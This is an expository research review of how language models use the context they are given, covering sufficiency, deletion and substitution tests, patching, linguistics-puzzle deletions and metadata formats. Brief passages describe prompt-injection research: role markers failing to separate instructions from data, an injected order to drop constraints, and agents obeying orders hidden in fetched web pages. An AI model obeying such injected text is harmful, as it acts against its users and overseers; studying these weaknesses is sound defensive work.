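# Whether complete, well-formed and traceable inputs predict how a language model uses them

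## Input properties, and how a model's use of its input is measured

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its developers train it on a very large body of text, after which its internal numbers, called parameters, normally stay fixed. The context changes from one request to the next. It consists of everything the model receives for one answer, including instructions, the user's question, documents, notes from earlier sessions and results from tools such as a search engine. Parametric knowledge is information the model can produce from its training without having it in the context.

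People who build systems on language models often fill gaps in the records they give the model, attach dates and sources, and follow templates, because they assume that better input produces better answers. Testing that assumption requires defining "better input" and deciding how to tell whether a model used it.

### How a context reaches the model

*A Survey of Context Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) writes the context as C = A(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ), where the components cᵢ are system instructions, outside knowledge, descriptions of the available tools, memory, the current state of the user or the world, and the user's request. The function A formats each component and joins them end to end. The model assigns an output Y = (y₁, …, y_T) the probability P(Y | C) = ∏ₜ P(y_t | y₁ … y_{t−1}, C), so the probability of each token depends on C and the tokens already written.

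Language models most often get outside knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search component finds passages in a document collection that resemble the question, and the software adds the best few to the model's context. A passage may come with metadata, such as a date, a source name or a confidence score.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the chat template, a short script that turns a list of messages, each with a role such as system or user, into a single sequence of tokens with special markers around each message. In this standard arrangement, role markers, source names and dates sit in the same sequence as the prose, with no separate channel for them. Models follow the format because developers used it for the training conversations, and a label has only the effect that training gave it.

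That effect can be slight. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on about 2,300 examples to treat system text as instructions and user text as data. Swapping the contents of the two roles left the outputs largely the same, because the model had learned to rely on the type of task instead of the role markers. More training examples fixed this, but the model then turned out to rely on the position of the text. When a few general sentences came before the key instruction, its success rate against one constructed attack fell from 100% to below 50%. Adding empty filler tokens also made it follow the instruction less reliably.

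The same researchers gave GPT-3.5 a form of security training and added an order to drop its constraints. The model refused 99.8% of requests when the order was in the user's message and 99.2% when it was in the system message, where it had authority. Before that training, it refused 100% and 74%. These rates come from older or smaller models and may not hold for larger ones, but they show that a marker's presence alone does not make it work.

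### Completeness, structure and origin, apart from truth

Take an invented passage: "The Orsley Bridge opened to traffic in 1931", with the name of a county archive and a file number underneath.

A context is complete if it contains everything needed to determine the answer. For example, a context that gives a bridge's opening date is complete for the question of when the bridge opened. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a close formal counterpart, sufficiency. A context C is sufficient for a question Q if and only if some answer A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C. The definition omits the true answer by design, so a context with a wrong answer in it can be sufficient. A relevant context is not always sufficient. "Ali lives in Paris" is relevant to the question of which country Ali lives in, but he could live in Paris, Texas. Adding a sentence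 about his train ride from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

An input is structurally sound if it is well formed, does not contradict itself and has the parts its format calls for. Provenance is where a piece of the input came from. The World Wide Web Consortium's standard, *PROV-DM* (2013), defines it as a record of the people, institutions, things and activities involved in producing or delivering an item. Traceability is whether a reader can follow a claim back to its origin. The archive's name alone gives the bridge passage a source, but without the file number a reader might be unable to find the file.

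Changing only 1931 to 1947 makes the passage false, but it remains as complete and well formed as before, with the same archive and file number under it. The data quality standard ISO/IEC 25024 (2015) likewise lists separate measures for accuracy, completeness, consistency, credibility and traceability. In the glossary of arc42's *ISO/IEC 25012*, accuracy concerns agreement with real-world facts, while completeness concerns the presence of required information.

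### What a property must do to predict behaviour

A property of an input predicts what a model does only if varying the property while keeping the content fixed changes the output in a direction that can be forecast from the property. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) has a clean design of this kind. The same wrong calculation, 5 × 16 = 96, appears byte for byte in every condition, and only the role that wraps it differs, so any systematic difference in the output is due to the role. The direction of the change matters because a label that raised acceptance of a claim in one model and lowered it in another would influence both models but would not help predict how a third would respond.

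Completeness cannot be tested this way, because removing information changes the content. The nearest substitute is to compare matched contexts. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) keeps the question and the number of passages fixed, at five, and varies which passages are included. In one condition, two of the five are passages that the search component ranked highly but that lack the answer. Among the questions the model answered, 54.9% of its answers exactly matched the reference answer, compared with 56.9% when the passages were fully supportive. The difference was probably small because the context still contained the answer for all 1,000 questions.

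We distinguish four outcomes. A model *uses* a piece of input when the piece improves its answer. It *ignores* the piece when its answer would have been the same without it. It *obeys* when it carries out an instruction in the input, whether or not the result improves. For example, an agent (a model that works in steps, calling tools and reading their results) may follow an instruction to run every test after every edit, yet finish no more tasks than before. A model is *misled* when a piece of input moves its answer away from the correct one. A model can both obey and be misled, as when it carries out an order hidden in a fetched web page.

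### Measuring use from the output

Influence is the change in a model's output when an experimenter removes or alters a piece of the input and holds the rest fixed. The plainest test is deletion. Because a model's answers vary from run to run anyway, probabilities make a better comparison than single answers. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *CONTEXTCITE*, whose tool estimates the influence of each sentence in a context, take the original response R and compute

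log P(R | context, question) − log P(R | context without the passage, question).

A large drop means that the response depended on the passage. A drop near zero is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the passage or may have drawn the same fact from a second passage or from parametric knowledge. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient, so reliance on parametric knowledge is common enough to matter.

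Substitution avoids this difficulty by planting a value that the model would be very unlikely to produce on its own. In *CUB*, Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025) took Wikipedia passages and replaced the correct answer with a different one that fitted the sentence. This creates a knowledge conflict, which is a disagreement between two passages or, as here, between a passage and the model's parametric knowledge. If the planted value appears in the answer, it came from the passage. If it doesn't, the model may have rejected the altered passage as implausible even though it would have relied on the original. Substitution therefore measures how a model behaves under conflict, and is only indirect evidence of how it behaves otherwise.

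The scoring methods for such tests reflect different views of what a model should do. Hagström and colleagues give a point when the output matches the answer in a relevant context, whether or not that answer was planted. When the context is irrelevant, they give a point when the output matches the answer the model gave without context. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* makes nearly the same edit but counts only a refusal to answer as right. A model that repeats the planted value therefore gets full marks on the first measure and fails the second. Both measures are legitimate, but this means a high score for "context use" is not evidence of accuracy.

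Many models write a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that precedes the answer. A mention of an input passage in this text is stated use. It shows that the model reproduced or referred to the passage, and it may suggest a route to the answer worth testing. It does not show that the passage affected the answer, because a model can write "according to the archive" before an answer it would have given anyway. A hint in the input can also shift the answer while the reasoning gives a different ground for it. Researchers can determine whether a passage or hint affected the answer only by changing the input.

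Citation checking tests whether the cited passage supports the claim. This shows whether the citation is correct, but a citation is usually called faithful only if the passage also influenced the claim. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey, uses a looser standard, under which a RAG system's answer is attributable to the passages simply because the system supplied them. W3C counts one thing as derived from another only if the second influenced the first, so a painting does not derive from a paint that the painter mixed while working but never put on the canvas. The stricter standard is the right one for questions about what a model does with its input, because the passages a model ignores were also supplied to it.

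For example, suppose that the bridge's opening year appeared in a model's training data, and that a user asks the model for the year with the original passage in the context.

| Test | Result | Verdict on the passage |
|---|---|---|
| Citation check on the original answer | "1931", with a citation to the passage | It supports the answer |
| Deletion of the passage | "1931" | It made no difference |
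| Substitution of 1947 for 1931 in the passage | "1947" | It decides the answer |

All three tests worked correctly, but they measure different things. Deletion tests whether the model needed the passage to give its answer. It didn't, because its parametric knowledge held the same year. Substitution tests whether the model follows the passage when it conflicts with that knowledge, and the model does. The citation check compares two pieces of text, so it would give the same result even if the model had ignored the passage completely. Probabilities can also show influence that doesn't change the printed answer. If the probability of "1931" were 0.95 with the passage and 0.70 without it, the formula above would give a drop of about 0.31 (in natural logarithms), even though the answer stayed the same. A claim that a model "used" a source is therefore incomplete unless it names the intervention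 behind it.

### Attention weights, probes and patching

Other methods examine the model's internal computation. Most current language models are transformers, in which the internal representation of each token draws on those of earlier tokens in proportions set by attention weights. A weight measures only the share that one position contributes at one point in the computation, so a heavy weight on the passage doesn't establish what information that share carries or whether later layers keep it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues averaged the weights over all layers and all heads (the parallel attention units in each layer) and compared these averages with the effects of deletion. The averages did nearly as well as their own method on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini. Attention may give a first guess with little compute, but anyone who wants to rely on it for a new model has to run the deletions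 first.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, to test what information they carry. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) trains probes on the same content inside the tags of different roles. It reports that the style of a text determines which role the probes detect, and that the tags do not provide a reliable boundary. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model's answer depends on it. A probe can also fail because it is too simple to detect information that is present.

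Researchers can answer the further question by patching, which means intervening on the model's activations. They run the model on two inputs, say the bridge passage with 1931 and with 1947, copy the activations at one location from one run into the other, and see whether the answer flips. In causal tracing, a well-known form of patching, they corrupt the input until the model no longer gives the answer, then restore clean activations one location at a time to find which ones bring it back. Hagström and colleagues used a variant, path patching, to find the attention heads responsible for reliance on context or on memory, and then switched some of them off. With memory heads off, the models they modified this way followed false contexts perfectly in a set of simple synthetic sentences, but showed no similar improvement on Wikipedia questions or real fact-checking evidence. Patching can establish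 a cause inside the model, but only for the inputs tested, and it requires access to internals that the makers of closed models seldom grant.

### AUROC and correlation

Some experiments use a signal, such as a quality score or a probe's output, as a detector of good or bad cases. The usual measure of how well the detector performs is AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC measures only ranking, so a detector with a high AUROC may still lack a sensible cut-off.

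Spearman's ρ compares the ranks of two quantities and runs from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) to 1 (they always rise together), with 0 meaning no such tendency. Hagström and colleagues computed it between features of the input or the model and their score for context use. On unaltered Wikipedia passages, the correlations were weak, at −0.23 for context length and −0.19 for the rate of distracting material. A feature of the model correlated more strongly with context use. The stronger the model's parametric answer, the less it followed synthetic contexts that contradicted that answer (ρ = −0.44). They suggest that no input feature predicts enough by itself. That may be so, but long passages differ from short ones in much besides length, and a property that correlates weakly with context use across naturally varied examples could still have a strong effect when an experimenter changes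 only that property.

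## Problems with a necessary piece of the input removed

The most direct test of completeness is to take a context that determines an answer, delete a piece needed to determine it, and give the model the rest. Some earlier tests deleted the whole problem statement, which reveals little about any single part. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) deleted one example from each of 53 linguistic puzzles, so each altered puzzle differs from the original by one line.

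The puzzles come from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for school students. Each puzzle gives phrases in an unfamiliar language with their English translations, 16 pairs on average, and asks the solver to translate new phrases. The designers intend the examples to be enough for someone who has never seen the language to work out its rules. The context is therefore complete by design, whereas the completeness of most documents is a matter of judgement. The puzzles also have an official answer key.

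### The damage score

Majmudar and Filatova wanted to find, before running any model, an example whose removal would make a question unanswerable. A 2013 puzzle about Pali, a dead language related to Sanskrit, illustrates their method. It has six examples and eight questions, and separately gives the Pali words for "king", "god" and "village".

The first step is to split the examples into words at the spaces and find the words that occur in only one example. Example 3 is *samano tathāgato hoti*, "The philosopher is enlightened", and no other example contains *hoti* ("is"). The second step is to take each question together with its official answer and note which of the examples' words appear there. The question damage score of example j is then the number of questions that need a word found only in that example:

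D_Q(j) = |{q : some word needed for q occurs in example j and in no other example}|.

Two questions need the word *hoti*. One asks for the English of *rājo gāmassa devo hoti*, and the other for the Pali of "The meaning of the world is god". Majmudar and Filatova therefore mark example 3 for deletion and treat both questions as unanswerable without it. They call a puzzle fragile if any of its examples scores above zero, and robust otherwise. Of the 53 puzzles, 46 are fragile. They made two altered versions of each puzzle, one without its highest-scoring example and one without a randomly chosen example.

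The score is a rough guide because it treats words as indivisible. Applied literally, the formula would also count "The philosopher sits down" among the questions that example 3 damages, since the answer needs *samano*, and it would give example 1 a higher score than example 3. But a solver could rebuild *samano* from *samane* ("philosophers") in example 4 and the ending of *mahāmatto* ("minister") in example 1. Even *hoti* is still available after its example is removed, because it appears in the first of the two damaged questions, next to three words that the solver can translate as "king", "of the village" and "god". It isn't hard to guess that *hoti* means "is" and reuse it in the other question.

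Majmudar and Filatova accept part of this. They claim only that a fragile puzzle becomes unsolvable for someone who reasons with whole words, and they note that languages with many word endings may allow more. As a cross-check, they showed each model the original puzzle, its answer key and the altered version, and asked whether the answers still held. Of the 46 fragile puzzles, Gemini 3 Flash judged 33 unsolvable after the targeted deletion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged 28 unsolvable, and GPT-5.4 judged 23 unsolvable.

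### What the models answered

Majmudar and Filatova also had the same three models, accessed in March 2026, attempt each version of the puzzles once. They prompted the models to rely entirely on the puzzle's text, write "N/A" for any question they could not solve from it, and list the examples behind each answer. In the table below, "match" is the average share of answers identical to the official ones. "Abstained" is the number of puzzles, out of 53, on which the model abstained or produced no output. In the first two conditions, an abstention scores zero.

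| Model | Match: intact | Match: targeted deletion | Match: no examples | Abstained: intact | Abstained: targeted deletion | Abstained: no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.425 | 0.406 | 0.173 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.313 | 0.293 | 0.151 | 13 | 15 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.730 | 0.662 | 0.270 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The falls in accuracy are small partly because the averages include a majority of questions that the deletion did not affect. A deletion that damages two of eight questions can lower the score by at most 0.25. Only Gemini's fall was statistically significant.

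The abstentions are harder to dismiss. Across both kinds of deletion, GPT-5.4 abstained on 2 of 106 altered puzzles, Gemini on 6 and Claude on 30. Excluding puzzles on which the model had already abstained in the intact version leaves 0, 2 and 21. Claude's 21 were split almost evenly between random deletions (10) and targeted ones (11), so its abstentions didn't depend on whether the missing example mattered. When every example was removed, Claude abstained on fewer puzzles than when all of them were present, and Gemini never abstained.

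One weakness of these counts is that they are by puzzle, although the prompt asked for "N/A" question by question. The right response to the damaged Pali puzzle is to write "N/A" for two questions and answer the other six. A count of abandoned puzzles could easily miss a model that did this.

Gemini scored 0.88, or seven of eight, on the Pali puzzle both before and after the targeted deletion, so it must have answered at least one of the two damaged questions correctly. Majmudar and Filatova found 21 puzzles where Gemini scored at least as high on a version it had judged unsolvable as on the original. It scored higher on seven of them, including a Cherokee puzzle where its score rose from 0.70 to 0.90 after the targeted deletion. Majmudar and Filatova consider these seven especially hard to reconcile with the idea that the model derives its answers from the context.

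One attempt per version is too little evidence for that conclusion, because answers vary between runs. The same experiment also produced unexplained changes in the other direction. On a puzzle about Ulwa, Gemini's score fell from 1.00 to 0.60 after a deletion that it had classified as harmless. Some of the 14 ties are also uninformative; in one, both scores were zero. The results do establish that a correct answer is poor evidence that the context contained what the answer needed. Simpler support for this is that Gemini still matched 27% of the official answers when it was given no examples.

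Several explanations remain open. The puzzles and their answers are public, so a model may have memorised them. It may also know the language or a related one, or have rebuilt the missing form from parts of other words. Majmudar and Filatova describe their method as diagnostic, not causal, and don't try to separate these explanations. The limits they list include the small sample, the single random deletion per puzzle and the removal of only one example at a time.

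### Sufficient and insufficient passages

Joren and colleagues had earlier compared complete and incomplete contexts for ordinary factual questions. They sorted existing question-and-passage pairs by whether the passages were sufficient, as defined in the previous section, rather than deleting anything.

Human annotators labelled 115 difficult pairs without using the reference answers or any model's response. An answer may require several facts, but the context has to connect them. "Bob's mother was born in New York" isn't enough to answer where Bob was born, but the context is sufficient if it adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Inconclusive or contradictory passages count as insufficient. A later section covers what models do when named sources disagree.

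To label larger collections, Joren and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the definition and one worked example. They told it to break the question into smaller ones, answer those from the passages, and then output 1 or 0. Its labels matched the human labels on 93% of the pairs. A plain search for the reference answer in the passages matched them on 81%, so finding the reference answer is a usable but noticeably worse sign of completeness.

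The next table shows the results for the human-labelled pairs, of which 63 were sufficient and 52 were not. All the models date from 2024, so the figures don't describe current systems.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
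| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Correct answers fell steeply in every model when the context was insufficient, but the models differed in whether they abstained or answered wrongly instead. GPT-4o's abstentions rose by nearly 57 percentage points and its wrong answers by less than 3. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which made the fewest errors with sufficient context, gave wrong answers more than ten times as often when the context was insufficient. Someone who knew only that the context was incomplete could have predicted that both models would lose accuracy, but not the risk of a false answer from each.

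The loss of accuracy also depended on the questions. On FreshQA, a set of questions whose answers change over time, Gemini 1.5 Pro was correct 89.1% of the time with sufficient context and 41.2% without. On HotpotQA, which draws on Wikipedia, the figures were 67.5% and 49.4%. Joren and colleagues examined the correct answers that models gave with insufficient context. Some questions had only two possible answers, so a guess would often succeed. In other cases, the passages supplied part of the information needed and the model already knew the rest. Missing information should therefore matter most where guessing and the model's own knowledge are of little help.

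An incomplete context also has a different effect from no context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions when it had no passages and on 52% when it had some, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% to 18.6%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context may raise a model's confidence, whether or not it answers the question. GPT-5.4's results on the linguistic puzzles fit this suggestion, since it abstained on ten puzzles when it had no examples but on only one puzzle when a single example was missing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the opposite pattern.

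The 2024 models abstained on at least half of the insufficient pairs, far more often than the 2026 models did on damaged puzzles. This doesn't show that models have become worse at abstaining, because the missing information is harder to notice in the puzzles. A passage that omits someone's birthplace has an obvious gap, but a puzzle with 15 of its 16 examples looks intact, and a solver may notice that something is missing only after working out most of the grammar.

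### Complete contexts that produce worse answers

A model can have everything it needs in its context and still answer worse than it would from a shorter context with the same information. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems that models usually solve, split each into evidence and a question, and put thousands of tokens of filler between the two. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and the question, and counted any deviation from the original as a failure.

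With about 30,000 tokens in the context, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on these problems was 24.2% lower than with the short version. The filler was essays, which might have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. They then masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question, as in the short version, and the only remaining effect of the filler was the distance it created. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 47% at adding three numbers from a list of fifty, and from 86.1% to 66.5% on school mathematics problems.

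Distance doesn't fully explain the loss either. When Du and colleagues put the blank spaces before the evidence, so the evidence was right next to the question, Llama still lost up to 20 points. They connect this loss to a bias in how models learn to handle position.

Larger models held up much better. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the school mathematics problems, 1 on the multiple-choice problems and none on the additions, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the mathematics. Claude's results are omitted here because its published figures for two unrelated tasks are identical, probably by mistake. These models are also from an earlier generation, and the data don't provide a fixed penalty per thousand tokens that would apply to a new model.

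Much of the loss can be avoided by having the model first recite the relevant evidence, then solve the problem in a fresh context that contains only the recited text. When Du and colleagues did this with about 26,000 tokens of essay filler, Mistral-7B's accuracy on the mathematics problems rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. The gain may come from the shorter context, as they argue, or from making the model look up the evidence before it starts to reason. A model that can copy a passage on request doesn't necessarily consult it when solving the problem, so "perfect retrieval" in the recitation test shows only that the evidence was available to the model.

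In one of their examples, a model received x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, followed by 25,000 spaces. It restated the conditions and worked out that x2 was 100, but then concluded that x2 was unknown and x3 couldn't be determined. A model can therefore be wrong to abstain even when the context is complete, and a benchmark that contains only unanswerable questions would reward it for abstaining.

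### How an irrelevant sentence weakens a known answer

Irrelevant text can do harm at much shorter lengths. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) studied the effect inside open-weight models by measuring how text placed before "The capital of Germany is" changes the logit of "Berlin". A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities.

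| Text placed before the prompt | Change in the logit of "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers lowered the logit of "Berlin" almost as much as the false statement about Munich did, even though it mentions no other capital. If all other logits stayed the same, a drop of 2.3 would divide the odds of "Berlin" by about ten. "Berlin" might still be the model's first choice, but a smaller disturbance than before could then change that.

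Kukreja and colleagues found no sign that the sentence interferes with what the model retrieves about Germany, which could have been the cause. The model still built up information about Germany at the word "Germany", about as strongly as before. It also built up information about the irrelevant words, and some attention heads copied that information to the final position, where the model predicts the next token.

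They then looked for heads that attended to the irrelevant sentence and contributed less to the correct answer when it was present. They call these intrusion heads. To find out why the contribution fell, they split each head's output into the part that came from the added sentence and the part that came from everything else. The part from the added sentence promoted words connected with computers but had almost no direct effect on the score of "Berlin". The decrease came from the other part, because the heads passed on less from the question itself when the sentence was present.

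Kukreja and colleagues tested whether these heads affect the answer by blocking attention from the final position to the context in about ten of them per model, roughly 1% of all heads. They used four benchmarks that kept the original question and all its supporting evidence and added only irrelevant material. Blocking these heads recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average, and between 48.5% and 63.3% on the individual benchmarks. Blocking twenty heads, including some that also read useful context, recovered only 30.5%. They also replaced the model's whole internal state at the final position, at one layer, with the state from a run without the irrelevant material. This recovered 97.6%, but a user with a cluttered context doesn't have the clean run it requires.

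The findings concern base models, mostly of 7 to 8 billion parameters, before any training to follow instructions, and the block cannot distinguish irrelevant passages from relevant ones. Even so, they explain how adding a true, harmless sentence can make a context less useful. The section on instruction files covers whether over-full files harm coding agents in a comparable way.

### The cost of ignoring irrelevant text

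A remedy that makes a model ignore irrelevant text may also make it ignore useful text. When Kukreja and colleagues restored the outputs of all the attention heads in the middle layers to their values without context, they recovered 41–90% of the lost support for the correct answer, but also removed 45–87% of the benefit of a sentence that stated the answer.

CUB, the benchmark by Hagström and colleagues, tests for this trade-off with three kinds of passage. Besides the conflicting passages described earlier, it contains gold passages, which are relevant and correct, and irrelevant passages, which don't help answer the question. For questions based on Wikipedia, the irrelevant passage is the one that a ranking model ranked as most relevant among the other paragraphs of the same page, so it resembles the near misses that a search component returns.

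Hagström and colleagues tested seven techniques for improving context use on as many as nine models. Averaged over gold, conflicting and irrelevant passages, the net gain was close to zero on both the Wikipedia questions and a fact-checking set. Switching off memory heads made models follow conflicting passages more often, but also made them more vulnerable to irrelevant ones. A method that weighs the model's answers with and without the context had the opposite effect. Asking the model in a separate step whether a passage was relevant clearly helped with irrelevant passages, but did little to improve how it used gold ones. The passages in their benchmark, CUB, are no longer than a paragraph, so it doesn't cover the lengths at which Du and colleagues saw their largest losses.

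### Accuracy and abstention

Completeness predicts accuracy mainly in one direction. If a necessary fact is missing and the model cannot recall, infer or guess it, accuracy on that question will fall. If every necessary fact is present, the answer may still be wrong, and how often depends on the model, the length of the context and what else is in it. The prediction also holds only for questions that depend on the missing fact, so an average over a whole puzzle or document can hide the loss almost completely.

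Abstention is a separate behaviour, and training can change it greatly, sometimes in unexpected ways. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 2,000 questions with passages and changed the answer to "I don't know" for 400 of those with insufficient context. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, the model abstained 11.8% of the time before this training and 2.2% afterwards, while its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to 74.8%. Fine-tuning on the reference answers alone reduced abstentions to zero, so the "I don't know" examples had some effect, but not enough to offset the tendency to answer that the model learned from the rest of the training.

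A system could instead refuse whenever a labelling model finds the context insufficient, but it would then lose every correct answer that the model can give without sufficient context. Joren and colleagues got better results by combining the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate that its answer was right, and having a small separate classifier use both to decide when to withhold the answer. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions in HotpotQA, its answers were over 5 points more accurate with this method than with the model's confidence alone. The label gave no improvement with Gemma 2 27B on MuSiQue, where the model was right only 18.4% of the time.

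## Dates, confidence scores and sources attached to retrieved facts

Metadata can show when a retrieved fact holds, how reliable it is and where it came from. In *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?*, Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović (2026) tested whether such metadata improves answers. They used six sets of questions and collected more than 24,000 responses from four models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B. All four are well behind today's strongest models.

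### Five versions of the context

The models received the retrieved evidence in five versions, each building on the one before:

1. *Plain passages* are ordinary stretches of text, as a search component returns them.
2. *Blank-field records* split the evidence into single facts and write each in JSON, a data format with named fields, quotation marks and braces. The records have fields for metadata, but these are empty.
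3. *Dated records* add the dates from which and until which each fact holds.
4. *Scored records* add a confidence score between 0.2 and 1.0 and a note of any documented disagreement between sources.
5. *Full records* add source details: a web address, the date of extraction and a count of verifications.

The record design comes from an earlier retrieval system by the same researchers, described in *NuggetIndex* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and Mitrović, 2026). The system stored each fact as a subject, a predicate and an object, with an interval [t_s, t_e) that includes its start and excludes its end. If the text gave no start date, the system used the document's date. If it gave no end date, the interval stayed open. A date in such a record can therefore be an unchecked inference.

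In the new experiment, the instructions to the models named the metadata fields but did not explain how to use them.

Earlier evaluations compared enriched records with plain passages, which changes the format and the metadata at the same time. The records with blank fields make it possible to measure each effect separately. Their score minus the score for plain passages gives the effect of the format, and any further change when the fields are filled in must come from the metadata.

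### What each addition did to the score

TempLAMA, one of the six sets, asks questions whose answer depends on a date, such as which team Peyton Manning, an American football player, played for as of 2012. TempLAMA and MuSiQue, the multi-fact questions from the previous section, both use token F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. With plain passages, the two GPT-4.1 models averaged 0.717 on TempLAMA and 0.315 on MuSiQue. The changes from there, in the order blank fields, dates, confidence and conflict notes, and source details, were:

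TempLAMA: −0.008 + 0.220 − 0.005 − 0.011 = +0.196

MuSiQue: −0.078 − 0.013 + 0.010 + 0.049 = −0.032

Zerhoudi and colleagues report the effect of source details on TempLAMA as −0.011 in their table and −0.040 in their text. The table's figure fits the rest of their data. Full records scored 0.913 on average, which is 0.196 above the starting point, but with −0.040 the total would be only +0.167.

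They conclude that adding more metadata reduces accuracy "on every benchmark". TempLAMA's net gain of 0.196 contradicts that claim as stated. They argue that the score there peaked with dated records and then fell. But the two later changes, −0.005 and −0.011, have standard errors of 0.010 and 0.008, so either could easily be due to chance.

The blank-field records are the right baseline for a claim about metadata, and the claim looks even weaker against them. The middle column below is the total change minus the effect of the format.

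| Benchmark | Plain passages to blank-field records | Blank-field to full records | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TempLAMA (facts at a given date) | −0.008 | +0.204 | +0.196 |
| MuSiQue (several facts combined) | −0.078 | +0.046 | −0.032 |
| HotpotQA (several facts, with distractors) | −0.040 | −0.023 | −0.063 |
| SimpleQA (single facts) | −0.020 | +0.010 | −0.010 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | +0.012 | −0.018 | −0.006 |
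| TimeQA (dated facts in paragraphs) | −0.035 | −0.001 | −0.036 |

Metadata raised the score on three benchmarks and lowered it on three. On MuSiQue, the format lowered the score, and metadata recovered more than half of the loss. The last four rows come from GPT-4.1-mini alone, and several of the changes are tiny. In the screening runs, which had 50 questions per condition, a single changed answer moves an exact-match score by 0.02. A weaker version of the claim does hold. On every benchmark, some simpler context scored higher than the full records, though the difference was often small enough to be due to chance.

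The same experiment also varied how the system searched. On MuSiQue, templates that split a question into smaller searches raised the score for plain passages by 0.090, more than any kind of metadata did there. The benchmark's own reference breakdowns raised it by 0.152. Having the model split the question without a template did not improve the score, and on HotpotQA the templates lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score by 0.070.

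### The cost of JSON

Zerhoudi and colleagues then replaced JSON with Markdown, a lighter format in which each record is a heading followed by short labelled lines. With blank fields, this raised the MuSiQue score by 0.086, enough to cancel the loss of 0.078, and left TempLAMA unchanged. It also cut input tokens by 28–36%. With full records, Markdown scored 0.037 higher than JSON on MuSiQue and 0.013 higher on TempLAMA. Markdown scored above zero on 37 MuSiQue questions where JSON had scored zero, and the reverse was true of 13.

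They attribute the JSON penalty to splitting passages into single facts, which removes the connecting words and narrative order that a model needs to link them. This can't be the main cause, because the Markdown records were split the same way. JSON syntax alone doesn't seem to explain the penalty either, since wrapping MuSiQue's original paragraphs in JSON without splitting them lowered the score by only 0.014.

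The loss may come from combining a verbose format with short records, since repeated field names, quotation marks and braces then take up a larger share of the context. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source models, reports that across 771,000 samples that included tool descriptions, Markdown used 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON on average and up to about 48% fewer for small tools. These figures measure length, not accuracy. Du and colleagues' results with blank filler make it plausible that extra syntax also lowers accuracy, but a direct test would have to pad the Markdown records to the length of the JSON ones.

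*Structured Context Engineering for File-Native Agentic Systems* (2026) compared formats for agents that look up information in files and found no significant overall difference, with 74.9% accuracy for Markdown and 72.3% for JSON. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better with JSON. Llama 4 Scout scored 72% with Markdown and 59% with JSON, while Kimi K2 scored 71% with Markdown and 77% with JSON. The direction of the effect varies too much between models to predict whether a structured format will raise or lower accuracy.

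### Dates that settle the answer

Dates raised the TempLAMA score because they supplied information needed to answer the question. For the Manning question, the plain passages contradicted each other about his team. GPT-4.1-mini gave the answer in the first passage, the Indianapolis Colts, and scored zero. With validity dates, it answered correctly. Contradictory passages are insufficient under Joren and colleagues' definition, and the dates made them sufficient. Much of this gain therefore comes from completing the context, as described in the previous section, and is little evidence of the effect of metadata itself.

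A model that already knows the answer should gain less from full records, and the results roughly fit. When full records replaced plain passages, GPT-4.1-mini gained 0.273, Llama-3.1-8B 0.227, Qwen3-32B 0.160 and GPT-4.1 0.120. Zerhoudi and colleagues emphasise that GPT-4.1-mini with full records beat GPT-4.1 with plain passages by nearly 19 points, 0.947 to 0.760, but only GPT-4.1-mini had the metadata in that comparison. With full records, GPT-4.1 would score about 0.880, which is still about 7 points behind the smaller model.

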